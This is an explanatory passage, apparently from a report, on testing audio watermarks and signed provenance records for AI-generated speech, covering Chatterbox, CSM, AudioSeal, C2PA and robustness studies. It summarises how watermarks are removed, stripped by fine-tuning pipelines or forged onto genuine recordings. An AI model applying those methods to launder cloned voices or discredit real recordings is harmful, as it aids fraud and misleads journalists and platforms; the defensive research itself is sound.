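The same goes for fine-tuned versions. In *BanglaBox*, Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) adapted Chatterbox to the Bangla spoken in Bangladesh. They retrained only the component that predicts speech tokens and left the voice encoder and the component that turns tokens into sound unchanged. They write in their ethics statement that the fine-tuned model "inherits" PerTh and that the watermark is "applied unconditionally to every generated waveform". BanglaBox inherits PerTh as a step in the program.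 That step may well mark every file from the released code, but the weights are public too, and someone who loads them into code without PerTh will get unmarked Bangla speech. If Resemble AI had instead trained a watermark into the component that produces the sound, BanglaBox would have inherited it with the weights, because the team didn't retrain that component.

A new pipeline can also affect a watermark that it keeps. For long texts, BanglaBox generates one sentence at a time, trims the silence at the end and inserts pauses of 0.2 seconds. If it watermarks each sentence separately, the pauses have no watermark. This is unlikely to matter much, but a test on single sentences would not cover it.

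Some users object to any default watermarking. In *Watermark*, on the model's Hugging Face page, eugenc33 compared it to giving someone a free sandwich with your initials carved into the bread, and argued that a company should either trust its open licence or not release the model. Resemble AI replied that people who dislike the watermark do not have to use the model, that voice cloning can be used for fraud, and that honest users have nothing to worry about.

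Resemble AI announces its watermark openly and its licence permits removal, so the complaint that it "sneaks" the mark in is unfair. The users most likely to remove the mark are the fraudsters the company mentions, but honest users can also have reasons for concern. Someone who has lost their speech and talks through a clone of their own voice may not want a platform to label every sentence as AI-generated. In the AudioSeal paper, San Roman and colleagues warn that watermarks could help governments track dissidents or companies identify whistleblowers. That risk depends largely on the payload, which a user can check by extracting it from clips made on two different computers. The payload could identify a person if it changes from user to user, but only the software if it is always the same.

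Watermarking by default is useful because most people keep the default settings, so their clips remain easy to label. But it is weak evidence that a model is safe against deliberate fraud.

### Running the presence test

To test a claim such as "every file from the Chatterbox package is watermarked", the tester needs the matching detector and, for some designs, a key. The watermark's name may not be enough to find them. "PerTh" now refers to two systems. According to Resemble AI's *Resemble Watermarker*, the original is open source, while the newer PerTh Multimodal is for enterprise customers. With AudioSeal, a maker can train its own private watermark generator and detector, because the *AudioSeal* page in Meta's AudioCraft documentation offers the training code as well as finished models. The public detector may then miss the watermark even though the maker's claim is true.

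Testers can avoid most false alarms of this kind with a quick control test. They watermark a human recording with the published program and confirm that the detector finds the mark. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the setup, such as the use of a SilentCipher model for the wrong sampling rate.

The tester then generates speech with the unmodified shipped code, varying the voice, language, text length, emotional style and settings as ordinary users would. This sample gives the miss rate. A second sample, of unmarked human speech, gives the false positive rate, and it should include phone calls, noisy rooms and cheap microphones as well as clean audiobooks. The tester can also run the same model with watermarking switched off. If the detector flags those clips too, it is responding to some feature of the model's speech rather than the watermark.

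The tester has to fix the threshold before looking at the results. In their main robustness tests, San Roman and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each kind of edit, picking the one that gave the highest accuracy on the same clips they were scoring. This is reasonable for comparing two watermarks, but a newspaper with one suspicious clip can't choose a threshold this way, so its error rates may be higher.

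If the detector finds the watermark in all 300 generated clips, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate, with 95% confidence. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6%. The rule also applies to false alarms on human recordings. If there are none in 300 recordings, the false positive rate is probably below 1%, but showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 recordings without a false alarm.

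A good test report gives both error rates, the threshold, the number and kinds of clips, and the exact versions of the model, code and detector. The result applies only to the pipeline tested, so a pass for the Chatterbox package would not cover Resemble AI's hosted service, BanglaBox's long texts or a version rewritten in Rust. Ahmed and colleagues state that third parties can detect BanglaBox's output. This is plausible, and quite easy to test because PerTh's detector is public, but they give no detection rate.

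### When matching bits are a coincidence

Some detectors decide that a watermark is present by comparing the bits they extract with the payload they expect. They produce bits from any audio, marked or not, so an unmarked clip can match by luck. If each bit from unmarked audio is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, a full match with a 16-bit payload has probability

1/2¹⁶ = 1/65,536.

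Compression or noise can flip a bit or two in a marked clip, so a detector may accept any string that matches at least 14 of the 16 bits. Of the 65,536 possible strings, 1 matches all 16 bits, 16 match exactly 15, and 120 match exactly 14. The false positive rate is therefore 137/65,536, or about 0.2%, which is 137 times the rate when all 16 bits must match.

The problem grows if the payload identifies users. If a service gives 1,000 customers random payloads and compares an unmarked clip with all of them, the clip has about an 88% chance of matching at least one in 14 or more places. This is why AudioSeal has a separate output for presence and checks the payload only after that output has flagged the clip. Even so, identifying the source is harder than detecting the watermark. In their introduction, San Roman and colleagues write that AudioSeal can "almost perfectly" attribute audio to one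 of 1,000 models, even after edits. In their results, averaged over a range of edits, it detected and correctly attributed 59% of the clips. It attributed about 9% of the clips it detected to the wrong model.

This arithmetic assumes that unmarked speech produces random bits, but San Roman and colleagues found a case where it doesn't. They ran the decoder of WavMark, an earlier watermark with 32 bits per second of audio, on 10,000 genuine speech samples. The raw bit scores centred on 0.38 instead of the expected 0.5, so the decoder was strongly biased towards 0. With a payload of all zeros, the real false positive rate was far above the theoretical one.

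A small bias in the decoder can greatly change the false positive rate. For example, suppose a decoder reads 0 from genuine speech 70% of the time instead of 50%. The chance of at least 14 matches rises from 0.2% to about 10% for a payload of 16 zeros, and falls to almost zero for a payload of 16 ones. The false positive rate then depends on which payload the maker chose, so a formula that leaves out the payload can't give it.

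Token watermarks need the same check. If the theory is right, unmarked clips should have a median p-value of 0.5, where a clip's p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as its own arising by chance. In Milis and colleagues' tests of unmarked speech from two models, the median was 0.495 for Spark-TTS but 0.19 for CosyVoice3. A threshold that should flag 1% of unmarked clips would therefore probably flag more of CosyVoice3's. These clips were synthetic, and human speech might behave differently, so a count of false alarms on recordings of real people is better evidence than any calculation.

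### How many flagged clips are really marked

A low false positive rate can still leave a platform with many wrong flags if marked clips are rare. Suppose that a platform checks a million clips, of which 10,000 are marked, and that the detector catches 95% of those, or 9,500. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 990 of the 990,000 unmarked clips. The share of flags that are correct is

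9,500 / (9,500 + 990) ≈ 91%.

With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 9,900 clips, and the share of flagged clips that are actually marked drops to 9,500/19,400, or about 49%. The detector still finds marked clips just as well, but a flag is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

| False positive rate | Marked clips flagged | Unmarked clips flagged | Flags that are correct |
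|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

The rarity of marked clips matters just as much. If only 1,000 of the million clips were marked, even the 0.1% detector would be right for only about 49% of the clips it flagged. San Roman and colleagues note that at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that handles a billion clips a day would have to review a million false alarms each day. A platform should therefore not remove clips automatically because of a single flag unless it has measured a much lower false positive rate on its own uploads.

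This is also why 300 human recordings are too few for a test on behalf of a platform: with that many, a tester cannot distinguish the first row of the table from the second. A newspaper checking one clip that a source has already questioned is in a better position, because that clip is much more likely to be marked than a random upload.

An unflagged clip may still be a clone. In the first example, only about 1 in 2,000 of the unflagged clips carries the watermark, but any number of the others could be clones made with other models, or with the same model after someone removed the watermarking step.

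### Who holds the key

A maker must also decide who can run the check. Depending on the design, the "key" may be a secret number, an expected payload or the detector's weights.

| Arrangement | Who can check a clip | Who can add the watermark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The maker, or people who ask it | The maker, if it also keeps the marking program | Outsiders have to trust the maker's answer |
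| Shared with partners | The maker and its partners | Often the same people | One leak makes the key public |
| Published | Anyone | Usually anyone | A genuine recording can receive a false mark |

San Roman and colleagues recommend publishing the training code but keeping the detector's weights secret, because an attacker who has the detector can adjust a clip until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The maker can still let people check individual clips through an online service. But a newspaper that uses the service reveals to the maker which recording it is investigating, and it can't measure the detector's error rates properly unless the maker allows thousands of queries.

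Sharing the key with a few newsrooms and platforms makes checks more independent, but in some designs it also lets them forge the watermark. Chu and colleagues use one key for both embedding and detection, so any partner who can detect the watermark can also add it to speech. AudioSeal has separate networks for embedding and detection, so a maker could give partners only the detector.

Open models limit these choices because the marking program for a post-hoc watermark has to come with the model. Anyone can then add the watermark to a genuine recording and make it look synthetic, even if the detector is secret. Keeping the detector secret makes removal harder, but it also prevents the independent checks that openness is supposed to allow. PerTh's original version has a public marking network and a public detector, so anyone can test Chatterbox's claim but can also forge the watermark.

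CSM, an open speech model from the company Sesame, also has a public watermark key. The repository *csm voice cloning*, which builds on CSM, includes a file called watermarking.py that uses SilentCipher and lists the key as five numbers. A comment above the key warns that it "is public, it is not secure" and tells developers who use CSM in another application to choose a new key and keep it secret. The key almost certainly comes from Sesame, because the company's own online demo has a file of the same name, and the comment and the key's label both refer to CSM. The key is deliberately public, which lets outsiders test for CSM's watermark but also means that a match can't prove CSM produced a recording.

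Choosing a private key, as developers are advised to do, gives less protection than it seems to. In SilentCipher, the key's five numbers are the message hidden in the audio, and Sony's public software can read them from a marked clip. They stay private only until someone with that software obtains one of the developer's recordings. The key of a token watermark is different, because it determines which tokens the program favours and never appears in the audio as a message. When a maker is said to "keep its watermark key secret", it is worth asking which kind of key it is.

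## Testing whether a watermark survives and what it proves

A watermark is easiest to detect in a file that comes straight from the model. By the time a newspaper receives a suspicious clip, a messaging app has probably compressed it, someone may have played it through a speaker and recorded it on another phone, and whoever made it may have tried to remove the watermark. A developer who calls a watermark "robust" is claiming that it survives such changes, which needs a separate test on altered clips.

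### Designing a fair test

The tester puts marked and unmarked recordings through the same processing, because processing can cause false alarms as well as misses. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), which proposes a watermark for generated speech, sets every threshold on unmarked speech and reports the false positive rate again after processing. As in the presence test, the tester has to use the same threshold for every kind of processing.

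Testing starts with ordinary handling, which includes MP3 or Opus compression, the narrow bandwidth of a phone line, background noise, cropping, and playback followed by re-recording. If the watermark doesn't survive these, a detector will miss many clips that nobody has tampered with.

The next things to test are neural codecs, denoisers and vocoders (networks that rebuild a waveform from a picture of its frequencies). They damage a watermark more than MP3 does because they generate a new waveform. A codec that keeps only what listeners notice can discard the watermark, which is designed to go unnoticed.

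The last test is whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who have only general audio tools, attackers who can also query the detector, and attackers who know its internals. A test report should specify which of these it covers, because publishing a detector gives everyone access to its internals.

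The tester has to measure audio quality at each stage, since anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the recording. Two common automatic scores are PESQ (maximum about 4.6) and ViSQOL (maximum 5). Both compare the processed clip with the original, so regenerated speech that sounds fine but differs in detail can score low. A listening test is a useful check on these scores.

Developers usually simulate distortions while training a watermark, so a good result on those same distortions mostly shows that the training worked. Results on distortions not used in training better indicate how well the watermark will survive a new codec.

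### How nine watermarks fared

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest independent test. In *SoK*, they surveyed 22 watermarking schemes and reproduced nine that had public code. They applied 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings to speech and singing, and none of the nine survived them all. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the watermark and had no detector.

Twelve of the distortions were signal processing, such as noise, filtering and MP3 compression. Wen and colleagues tested a mild version that kept ViSQOL at 4 or above and a stronger one that kept it at 3 or above. They counted a watermark as surviving if the detector recovered more than 80% of the payload bits, compared with 50% for guessing. The table adds up their results and gives the greatest distance at which the watermark survived playback and re-recording on a laptop.

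| Watermark | Mild distortions survived (of 12) | Stronger distortions survived (of 12) | Farthest re-recording survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 11 | 10 | 2.5 m |
| WavMark | 10 | 4 | 0.5 m |
| Patchwork | 9 | 2 | 0.5 m |
| AudioSeal | 8 | 8 | None |
| FSVC | 8 | 5 | None |
| RobustDNN | 8 | 3 | None |
| Norm-space | 7 | 4 | None |
| audiowmark | 7 | 3 | None |
| SilentCipher | 4 | 1 | None |

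Changing the pitch defeated all nine watermarks, even when the audio still scored above 4 on ViSQOL, a measure of perceived quality. AudioSeal withstood noise, compression and filtering but failed when the testers stretched or cut the clip. SilentCipher, the watermark in Sesame's CSM, was the weakest of the nine. The tests did not include PerTh, the watermark in Chatterbox.

A watermark can survive by this standard even though its payload is no longer usable. If a detector recovers each of 16 bits correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it recovers the whole payload in only about 3% of clips (0.8¹⁶). It gets 14 or more bits right in only about 35% of clips. The standard can also make AudioSeal look worse than it is, because AudioSeal's separate output for whether a watermark is present may still work after the payload is lost.

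The re-recording results are much less certain than the others because they come from only five clips per watermark. In their discussion, Wen and colleagues name only WavMark and Timbre as surviving at half a metre, but their summary table also lists Patchwork as passing.

They also ran marked speech through five voice conversion models. For every watermark tested this way, bit recovery fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, so the payload was lost. ViSQOL scores ranged from 2.5 to 4.0 for the converted speech, against 4.9 for the marked originals, so some of the conversions clearly lowered measured quality. The quality data need some caution because two speaker-similarity scores for text-to-speech models in the same table are above 1, which is impossible for that measure.

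### Neural codecs

Wen and colleagues did not test neural codecs, but several teams did in 2026. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026), in *NeuMark*, found that AudioSeal and WavMark did well after most signal processing but much worse after codecs. Their own watermark works on a codec's internal codes, and its training included EnCodec. It scored 0.95 for detection after EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. After WavTokenizer, which compresses speech more heavily and was not used in training, it scored 0.50.

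*CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) started from Timbre, the strongest watermark in Wen and colleagues' tests, and added a neural codec called FACodec to the simulated distortions. This made the watermark much more robust but also easier to hear. To recover quality, Chernin and Fetaya made the detector focus on the most useful moments of a clip, and removed the watermark from the 10% of the time-frequency grid where it lowered the PESQ score most. They then repeated each of the 10 payload bits three times to regain some of the lost robustness.

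They tested CRAW on 2,620 clips with the threshold set at 1% false positives on clean audio. They report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked clips,

F1 = 2d / (d + 1.01),

where d is the share of marked clips that the detector finds. Solving for d gives figures that are easier to interpret. CRAW found about 96% of marked clips after FACodec, 98% after EnCodec and 71% after a third codec, TiCodec. Only FACodec was part of its training. The best of five older watermarks found about 8% after FACodec, 15% after EnCodec and 4% after TiCodec. CRAW also did well after denoisers and vocoders that it had not encountered in training, with detection rates of about 90% or more.

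The developers ran these tests themselves, although they have published the code. CRAW's average PESQ was 3.99, against 4.25 for AudioSeal, and the extra processing took about 0.15 seconds per clip on a graphics card. CRAW shows that a post-hoc watermark can survive codecs it was not trained on, but the TiCodec result means a maker cannot promise this for every codec.

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) helps explain why results vary so much between codecs. Juvela trained the same watermark seven times, changing only the codecs in the simulated distortions. The watermark carries no payload, and a fine-tuned codec decoder adds it while rebuilding the speech. The table gives the share of marked clips detected at a 1% false positive rate for three of the seven versions and for AudioSeal.

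| Processing after marking | No codec in training | EnCodec in training | Mimi and SNAC in training | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21% | 97% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 1% | 99.7% | 98% | 63% |
| DAC | 1% | 7% | 98% | 100% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 1% | 2% | 63% | 2% |
| Mimi | 1% | 1% | 84% | 1% |
| NanoCodec | 2% | 2% | 77% | 1% |
| Simulated room echo | 13% | 3% | 25% | 82% |
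| Three codecs in a row | 2% | 5% | 22% | 2% |

The version trained with EnCodec nearly always survived EnCodec but failed on almost everything else, including unprocessed clips. Training with Mimi and SNAC, two codecs that compress speech very heavily, gave the broadest protection. That version was not trained with EnCodec, DAC, SpeechTokenizer or NanoCodec. A maker who says that a watermark "survives neural codecs" should therefore name the codecs and say which were used in training.

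In a listening test with 26 participants, none of the watermarked versions differed clearly from natural speech. But Juvela's new watermark handled room echo much worse than AudioSeal, so it would be a poor choice for clips that people play aloud and record again. A newspaper may also get lower detection rates than those reported, because the threshold that gives 1% false positives can vary with the kind of processing.

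Results for the same watermark and codec can differ widely between studies. After EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second, Juvela detected 63% of AudioSeal clips, but Chernin and Fetaya's figures imply only about 8%. Juvela used AudioSeal's presence output, which indicates whether a clip is watermarked, while Chernin and Fetaya counted how many bits of each watermark's message matched. Counting bits therefore understates how often AudioSeal can detect that a watermark is present. Before comparing two percentages, a reader should check how the testers decided that a clip was marked.

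A watermark built into a model's weights is not necessarily more durable than one added to finished audio. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) points out that a model trained on marked audio, or given a decoder that adds a post-hoc watermark, inherits that watermark's weaknesses. *DuraMark* (2026) instead hides the signal in the timing of the speech as the model generates it. In its developers' own tests, detection stayed above 95% after the audio passed through several codecs and vocoders that defeated older watermarks.

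### Deliberate removal

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaMark*, tested their watermark against methods designed to remove watermarks. LambdaMark does not add a faint signal to the waveform. It passes the recording through a network that describes each moment of sound with 768 numbers, z, and shifts every description in the same direction:

z_w = z + α × ‖z‖ × f,

where the payload determines the direction f, ‖z‖ is the average size of the descriptions, and α controls the strength. A vocoder then generates new audio from z_w. The detector computes the descriptions again from the finished audio and averages them over the clip, so the small shift adds up while the differences between individual moments tend to cancel out.

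The team tested 100 marked and 100 unmarked LibriSpeech recordings. The detector was right 99.9% of the time across unprocessed audio and 11 common distortions. Training included random distortions of this general kind, but apparently no neural codecs or removal attacks. Of the two removal methods tested, one searches for damaging changes to a clip and the other learns a watermark's typical patterns from examples.

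| Processing | LambdaMark detected | AudioSeal detected | WavMark detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined MP3, OGG and Opus test | 75% | 2% | 25% |
| EnCodec | 70% | 13% | 0% |
| Removal by search | 91% | 23% | 4% |
| Removal by learned patterns | 97% | 0% | 29% |

LambdaMark was clearly ahead, with no false alarms in these four tests. But the team's claim that it is "robust against all evaluated removal attacks" is too strong, because it missed the watermark in a quarter of clips after ordinary compression and in 30% after EnCodec. An attack designed around LambdaMark's method might succeed more often than these two.

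The comparison with AudioSeal also needs checking. Li and colleagues recovered only 52% of AudioSeal's payload bits from unprocessed audio, barely better than guessing, while Wu, Huang and Toda recovered essentially all of them. This suggests a problem with how Li and colleagues read the payload. Juvela also detected every AudioSeal clip after MP3, OGG or Opus compression, so the settings behind the 2% figure must have been very different or much harsher.

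A removal test can only set a minimum for what attackers can do. A watermark that survives every known attack may fail against a new one, and the maker cannot strengthen the watermark in recordings already in circulation. This is one reason Wen and colleagues doubt that watermarks can protect recordings in the long term.

### Watermarks on a person's own recordings

A voice owner can also add a watermark to genuine recordings before publishing them. If a clone made from those recordings inherits the watermark, the owner has evidence of where the voice came from. The owner needs only the suspicious audio to check for the watermark, whereas the membership inference test for training data needs the model's weights.

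*Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Timbre, a watermark that a platform would add to its users' uploads so that voices cloned from them can be detected. Timbre repeats the payload throughout the recording, so the detector does not depend on timing. Its training simulates steps that many voice cloning systems share, such as discarding part of the signal and rebuilding the waveform.

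Whether a clone inherits the watermark depends on the cloning method. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned text-to-speech models on speech marked with Timbre, the models' output carried the payload with about 100% accuracy. The six other watermarks they tested this way did not survive. When they instead gave a zero-shot model a marked reference clip, the bits recovered from the clone were close to random for every watermark in that test, including Timbre. A fine-tuned model can learn the watermark as part of the voice because it trains on many recordings that share the same faint pattern. A zero-shot model summarizes the voice from one clip, and the pattern seems to get lost.

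Li and colleagues improved on the fine-tuning result. They fine-tuned three audio models on 2,500 marked recordings and generated 100 new samples from each. After full fine-tuning on LibriSpeech recordings, the detector found the watermark in 99% of samples from the speech model YourTTS, 100% from SemanticVocoder and 89% from AudioLDM2. The SemanticVocoder result is weaker evidence because LambdaMark itself uses that vocoder to generate marked audio. With a lighter form of fine-tuning, the AudioLDM2 figure fell to 69%.

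The number of recordings mattered for AudioLDM2 but made little difference for the other two models. With only 100 marked recordings, the detector found the watermark in 59% of AudioLDM2's samples. It raised no false alarms in the 100 unmarked samples from each model, but by the 3/n rule the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. The watermark also transferred less well to Spark-TTS, which generates discrete speech tokens, as many recent voice models do. The team had to strengthen the watermark to recover 74% of the payload bits from that model.

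These results are useful to a voice actor who suspects that a company trained a model on their recordings, but of little use to the mother in Arizona, because a scammer targeting a family would more likely clone a voice from a single clip. The VoiceMark watermark is designed to survive zero-shot cloning, but Wu, Huang and Toda tested it only against codecs and signal processing. A watermark also can't protect recordings that are already online without one.

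### Models that reject marked recordings

Developers could also try to stop an open model from cloning watermarked recordings, but users can delete an ordinary check from the code. Zhao, Meng and colleagues proposed building the block into the codec that reads the reference clip in *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (Interspeech 2025). They trained the codec to reproduce unmarked speech normally and to turn AudioSeal-marked speech into silence, then trained a version of VALL-E on the codec's output. A marked clip therefore gives the model little information about the speaker.

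| Measure | Unmarked reference clip | Marked reference clip |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners' rating, out of 5 | 3.64 | 1.27 |
| Word error rate | 15% | 51% |
| Speaker similarity | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The ordinary model scored 3.74 for unmarked clips, so the safeguard lowered listeners' ratings of honest users' clips only slightly. It also made most clones of marked voices too poor to use. However, speaker similarity fell less than the other measures, so the clones still retained some information about the voice.

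An attacker can try to edit the watermark out of the reference clip before cloning the voice. The team tested 14 kinds of edit, and the codec still classified 89% of clips correctly on average, with unedited clips included in that figure. However, its training had included most of these edits. One edit reduced accuracy to 50%, the level expected from guessing, but it also made unmarked clips nearly useless for cloning. After another, much milder edit, cloning from marked clips gave a word error rate of 32% and a speaker similarity of 0.81, so the refusal largely failed.

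An attacker could also replace the codec, but would then have to retrain the model to work with the new codec. Zhao and colleagues argue that this would take a lot of data and computing power, though they did not measure how much. A bigger problem is that the attacker can choose another model. Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2 are already available, and the safeguard works only if the model's maker and the voice owner use the same watermark. The safeguard could also block legitimate uses. If a platform marked every upload, a patient whose only surviving recordings came from that platform could not use such a model to rebuild their own voice.

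### Forged watermarks

Robustness tests check whether a real watermark disappears, but not whether someone can add a false one to a genuine recording. Adding one is easy when the marking program is public, as it is for PerTh. When the program is secret, an attacker may still be able to find a small change to the recording that triggers the detector.

An attacker can also replace one watermark with another. *Yours or Mine?* (2025) reports nearly 100% success in overwriting the original mark in tests on neural watermarks. *AudioNoisePrints* (2026) notes that open-source watermarks are especially exposed because the attacker can use the same public model that made the original mark. Making a watermark more robust does not prevent forgery and can even help the forger, since a forged mark from the same program will survive compression as well as a real one.

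Suppose a recording catches a mayor asking for a bribe. An ally of the mayor adds a public watermark to a copy, spreads that copy and invites journalists to run the detector. The detector correctly reports a watermark, but the recording is genuine. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) found that watermarked human speech can also mislead detectors that judge from the sound alone. Journalists who get a positive result on a disputed clip should look for earlier copies and ask who gains if the public believes the recording is fake.

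### What a result proves

*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* warns that detecting a watermark does not by itself prove origin. What a detection proves depends on what the detector found and who could have added it.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A watermark is present | Some part of the audio probably passed through that marking program | Whether the speech is synthetic, who made it and whether the speaker agreed |
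| No watermark is present | The clip probably did not come directly from a system that reliably marks its output | Whether it came from another model, or lost its mark later |
| A valid payload is present | The payload's owner probably marked the clip, if only the owner can add it | Who typed the text, and whether someone copied the payload |
| A watermark with a published key is present | Someone used a public program and key | Whether the model associated with that key produced the speech |

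A detected watermark is most convincing when the marking program is secret, the false positive rate is low and nobody has a strong motive to forge it. If few recordings are marked, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the false positive rate is low. A detector may also be responding to one marked sentence in an otherwise genuine recording.

The value of a missing watermark depends on what has happened to the clip. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a clip came from a service that marks all its output. If the detector finds nothing, the newspaper should multiply its previous odds that the clip came from that service by

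(1 − d) / (1 − f),

where d is the detection rate after the processing the clip went through, and f is the false positive rate. Juvela detected 99.2% of AudioSeal clips after EnCodec at 12 kilobits per second, with f at 1%. The odds would then fall to less than a hundredth of what they were. After Mimi, the detection rate was 1.3%, so the odds would hardly change. A newspaper that doesn't know the clip's history can't tell which of these applies, and deliberate removal lowers d further.

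A single detector for every kind of watermark does not yet work well. Sedaghati and colleagues trained a general detector on six watermarks and tested it on three others. It found only 9% of marked clips in one test set and 31% in the other, even before any further processing. Their dataset also includes PerTh, which they did not use to train or test the detector. A report that no watermark was found should therefore always list the watermarks the tester looked for.

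A payload can narrow down the source. If a hosted service gives each customer a different payload and keeps the marking program secret, a match may identify an account, though not necessarily the person who used it. The program must stay secret because a forger who has it could copy a customer's payload from a published clip.

The payload also tends to be more fragile than the mark. After EnCodec compression, Li and colleagues detected LambdaMark in 70% of marked clips but recovered only 54% of the payload bits. Errors may also concentrate in particular bits. In tests of the watermark *GAMW* (2026), one of the 16 bits was recovered correctly only about 66% of the time after EnCodec and then MP3 compression, and other combinations damaged other bits. Two models whose payloads differ in only one or two bits would therefore be easy to confuse.

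Once a watermark key is published, the payload no longer shows who added it. A clip that matches the key in CSM's public code may well be synthetic, because most people who run that code are generating speech with CSM. A match is therefore reasonable grounds for a platform to add a label that the uploader can contest. It is poor evidence in a dispute over whether a politician said something, because anyone who wanted to discredit a genuine recording could have added the mark.

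### The case for imperfect watermarks

Defenders of watermarks can accept these weaknesses and still argue for marking synthetic audio by default, because most users leave the mark in place. A platform can then use the mark to tell listeners that an advertisement uses a synthetic voice, and a newsroom can use it to identify a parody that has lost its caption. For these uses, surviving ordinary compression matters much more than surviving an expert attack.

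Some wrongdoers are careless, too. The magician who made the Biden robocall used a commercial service with his own account, and police traced the fake recording of the Maryland principal to a colleague. A watermark might have helped investigators in cases like these if it had survived as the recording spread. Wen and colleagues are right that none of the watermarks they tested is reliable against a determined attacker, but makers don't need that level of reliability to label ordinary output.

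The argument is much weaker for fraud. Suppose a model produces 1,000 clips, 900 for ordinary users and 100 for fraudsters. The ordinary users leave the watermark in, but 80 of the fraudulent clips lack it because someone removed it or skipped the marking step. If the detector finds 95% of the remaining marks, it detects the watermark in 855 ordinary clips and 19 fraudulent ones. The maker could truthfully report that the detector identifies 87% of all output, although it catches only 19% of the fraudulent clips.

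Family fraud is even harder to catch with a watermark, because a phone company or an app would have to check the call while it was happening. Some watermarks may survive a phone call's narrow bandwidth. Chernin and Fetaya reduced marked speech to 8,000 samples a second, a rate typical of traditional phone calls, and AudioSeal, Timbre and CRAW all remained almost fully detectable. But they did not test a real phone call, which adds compression, noise and dropouts, and neither did Wen and colleagues or Juvela. A fraudster can also use a model that never adds a watermark. A maker who cites a watermark as protection against this kind of fraud needs to show that someone will check the call in time and that the fraudster cannot easily switch to a model that doesn't add one.

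## Checking signed records and the identity of the model

A watermark usually carries a few dozen bits at most, enough to name a model but too few to describe who made a recording and what they later changed. A signed record can hold all of this information in the file alongside the sound, with a cryptographic signature that makes later changes detectable. Signatures can also help check whether the model someone runs is the one a laboratory tested.

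### What a signed record contains

The best-known format for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. "Provenance" means where a recording came from and how people made or changed it. C2PA (2026) calls the signed record a manifest in version 2.3 of its specification.

Suppose a radio station publishes an interview as an MP3. Its manifest begins with a set of statements, for example that a named app recorded the audio and that an editor trimmed it. A voice-cloning service could instead state that its model generated the speech. One of the statements contains a hash of the file. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces any data to a short string. The same data always gives the same string, even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make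 different data with a matching string.

The manifest also contains a "claim", which lists every statement and its hash. The station's software signs the claim with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature covers the audio indirectly, because changing the audio would change its hash, and replacing that hash would change the claim.

The manifest normally sits inside the audio file, so the file's hash has to leave it out. In MP3 and FLAC files, the code library *c2pa 0.84.0* (Docs.rs) stores the manifest in an ID3 tag, which also holds the song's title. *c2patool* (Docs.rs), the guide to a command-line program, lists MP3, M4A and WAV among the supported formats, and C2PA added Ogg Vorbis in version 2.3.

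### Verifying one

To check the interview, a listener opens it in a validator, a program that works through the manifest roughly as follows:

1. It finds the manifest. A file may contain several, and the last one is the one that applies to the current audio.
2. It checks the signature on the claim, then traces the signer's certificate back to an issuer on a list of trusted ones.
3. It checks that the certificate was in force at the time of signing and looks for signs that the issuer has revoked it.
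4. It hashes each statement and compares the result with the claim.
5. It hashes the audio and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

Under C2PA, a manifest is "valid" if it is intact and correctly signed, and "trusted" if its certificate also traces back to a listed issuer. The difference matters because anyone can create a key and sign with it. Users can add their own issuers, so two validators may give different results for the same file.

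If the interview passes, the holder of that key signed these statements, and the hashed parts of the file have not changed since. The statements may still be false. C2PA says its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that an attacker can also strip a manifest and attach a new one with altered statements. If a fraudster with a trusted certificate signed a clone as a microphone recording, it would pass all five steps. The listener has to ask who the signer is and how the signer would know. C2PA's list covers issuers of certificates for hardware and software, so the signature may identify an editing program and not the person speaking.

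The checks themselves can also fail. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examined the specification and several validators, using images as examples. Nikon had revoked a camera's certificate after a photographer showed how to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture. Months later, one validator still reported the picture's signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The specification allows a validator to skip the online revocation check and still report a manifest as trusted.

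The team also replaced timestamps without the validators noticing. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so an attacker can swap it. In a third case, an image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates explain some of these failures. Under C2PA's rules, a signature with a trusted timestamp can still be checked after the certificate expires, so the radio station should always add a trusted timestamp.

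Audio manifests use the same certificates and timestamps, so they share these weaknesses. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. That is sensible advice for anyone who would rely on one program's result alone. But a newsroom that runs two validators, checks for revocation itself and calls the signer can still learn something useful from a manifest.

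### How records get lost

Re-encoding an audio file breaks its link to the signed record. When a messaging app converts the interview from MP3 to Opus, listeners hear almost the same thing, but the bytes are different. If the app drops the manifest, the validator finds no record to check. If the app copies the manifest across, the hash no longer matches, and the validator can't distinguish a harmless conversion from an edit that changed a word.

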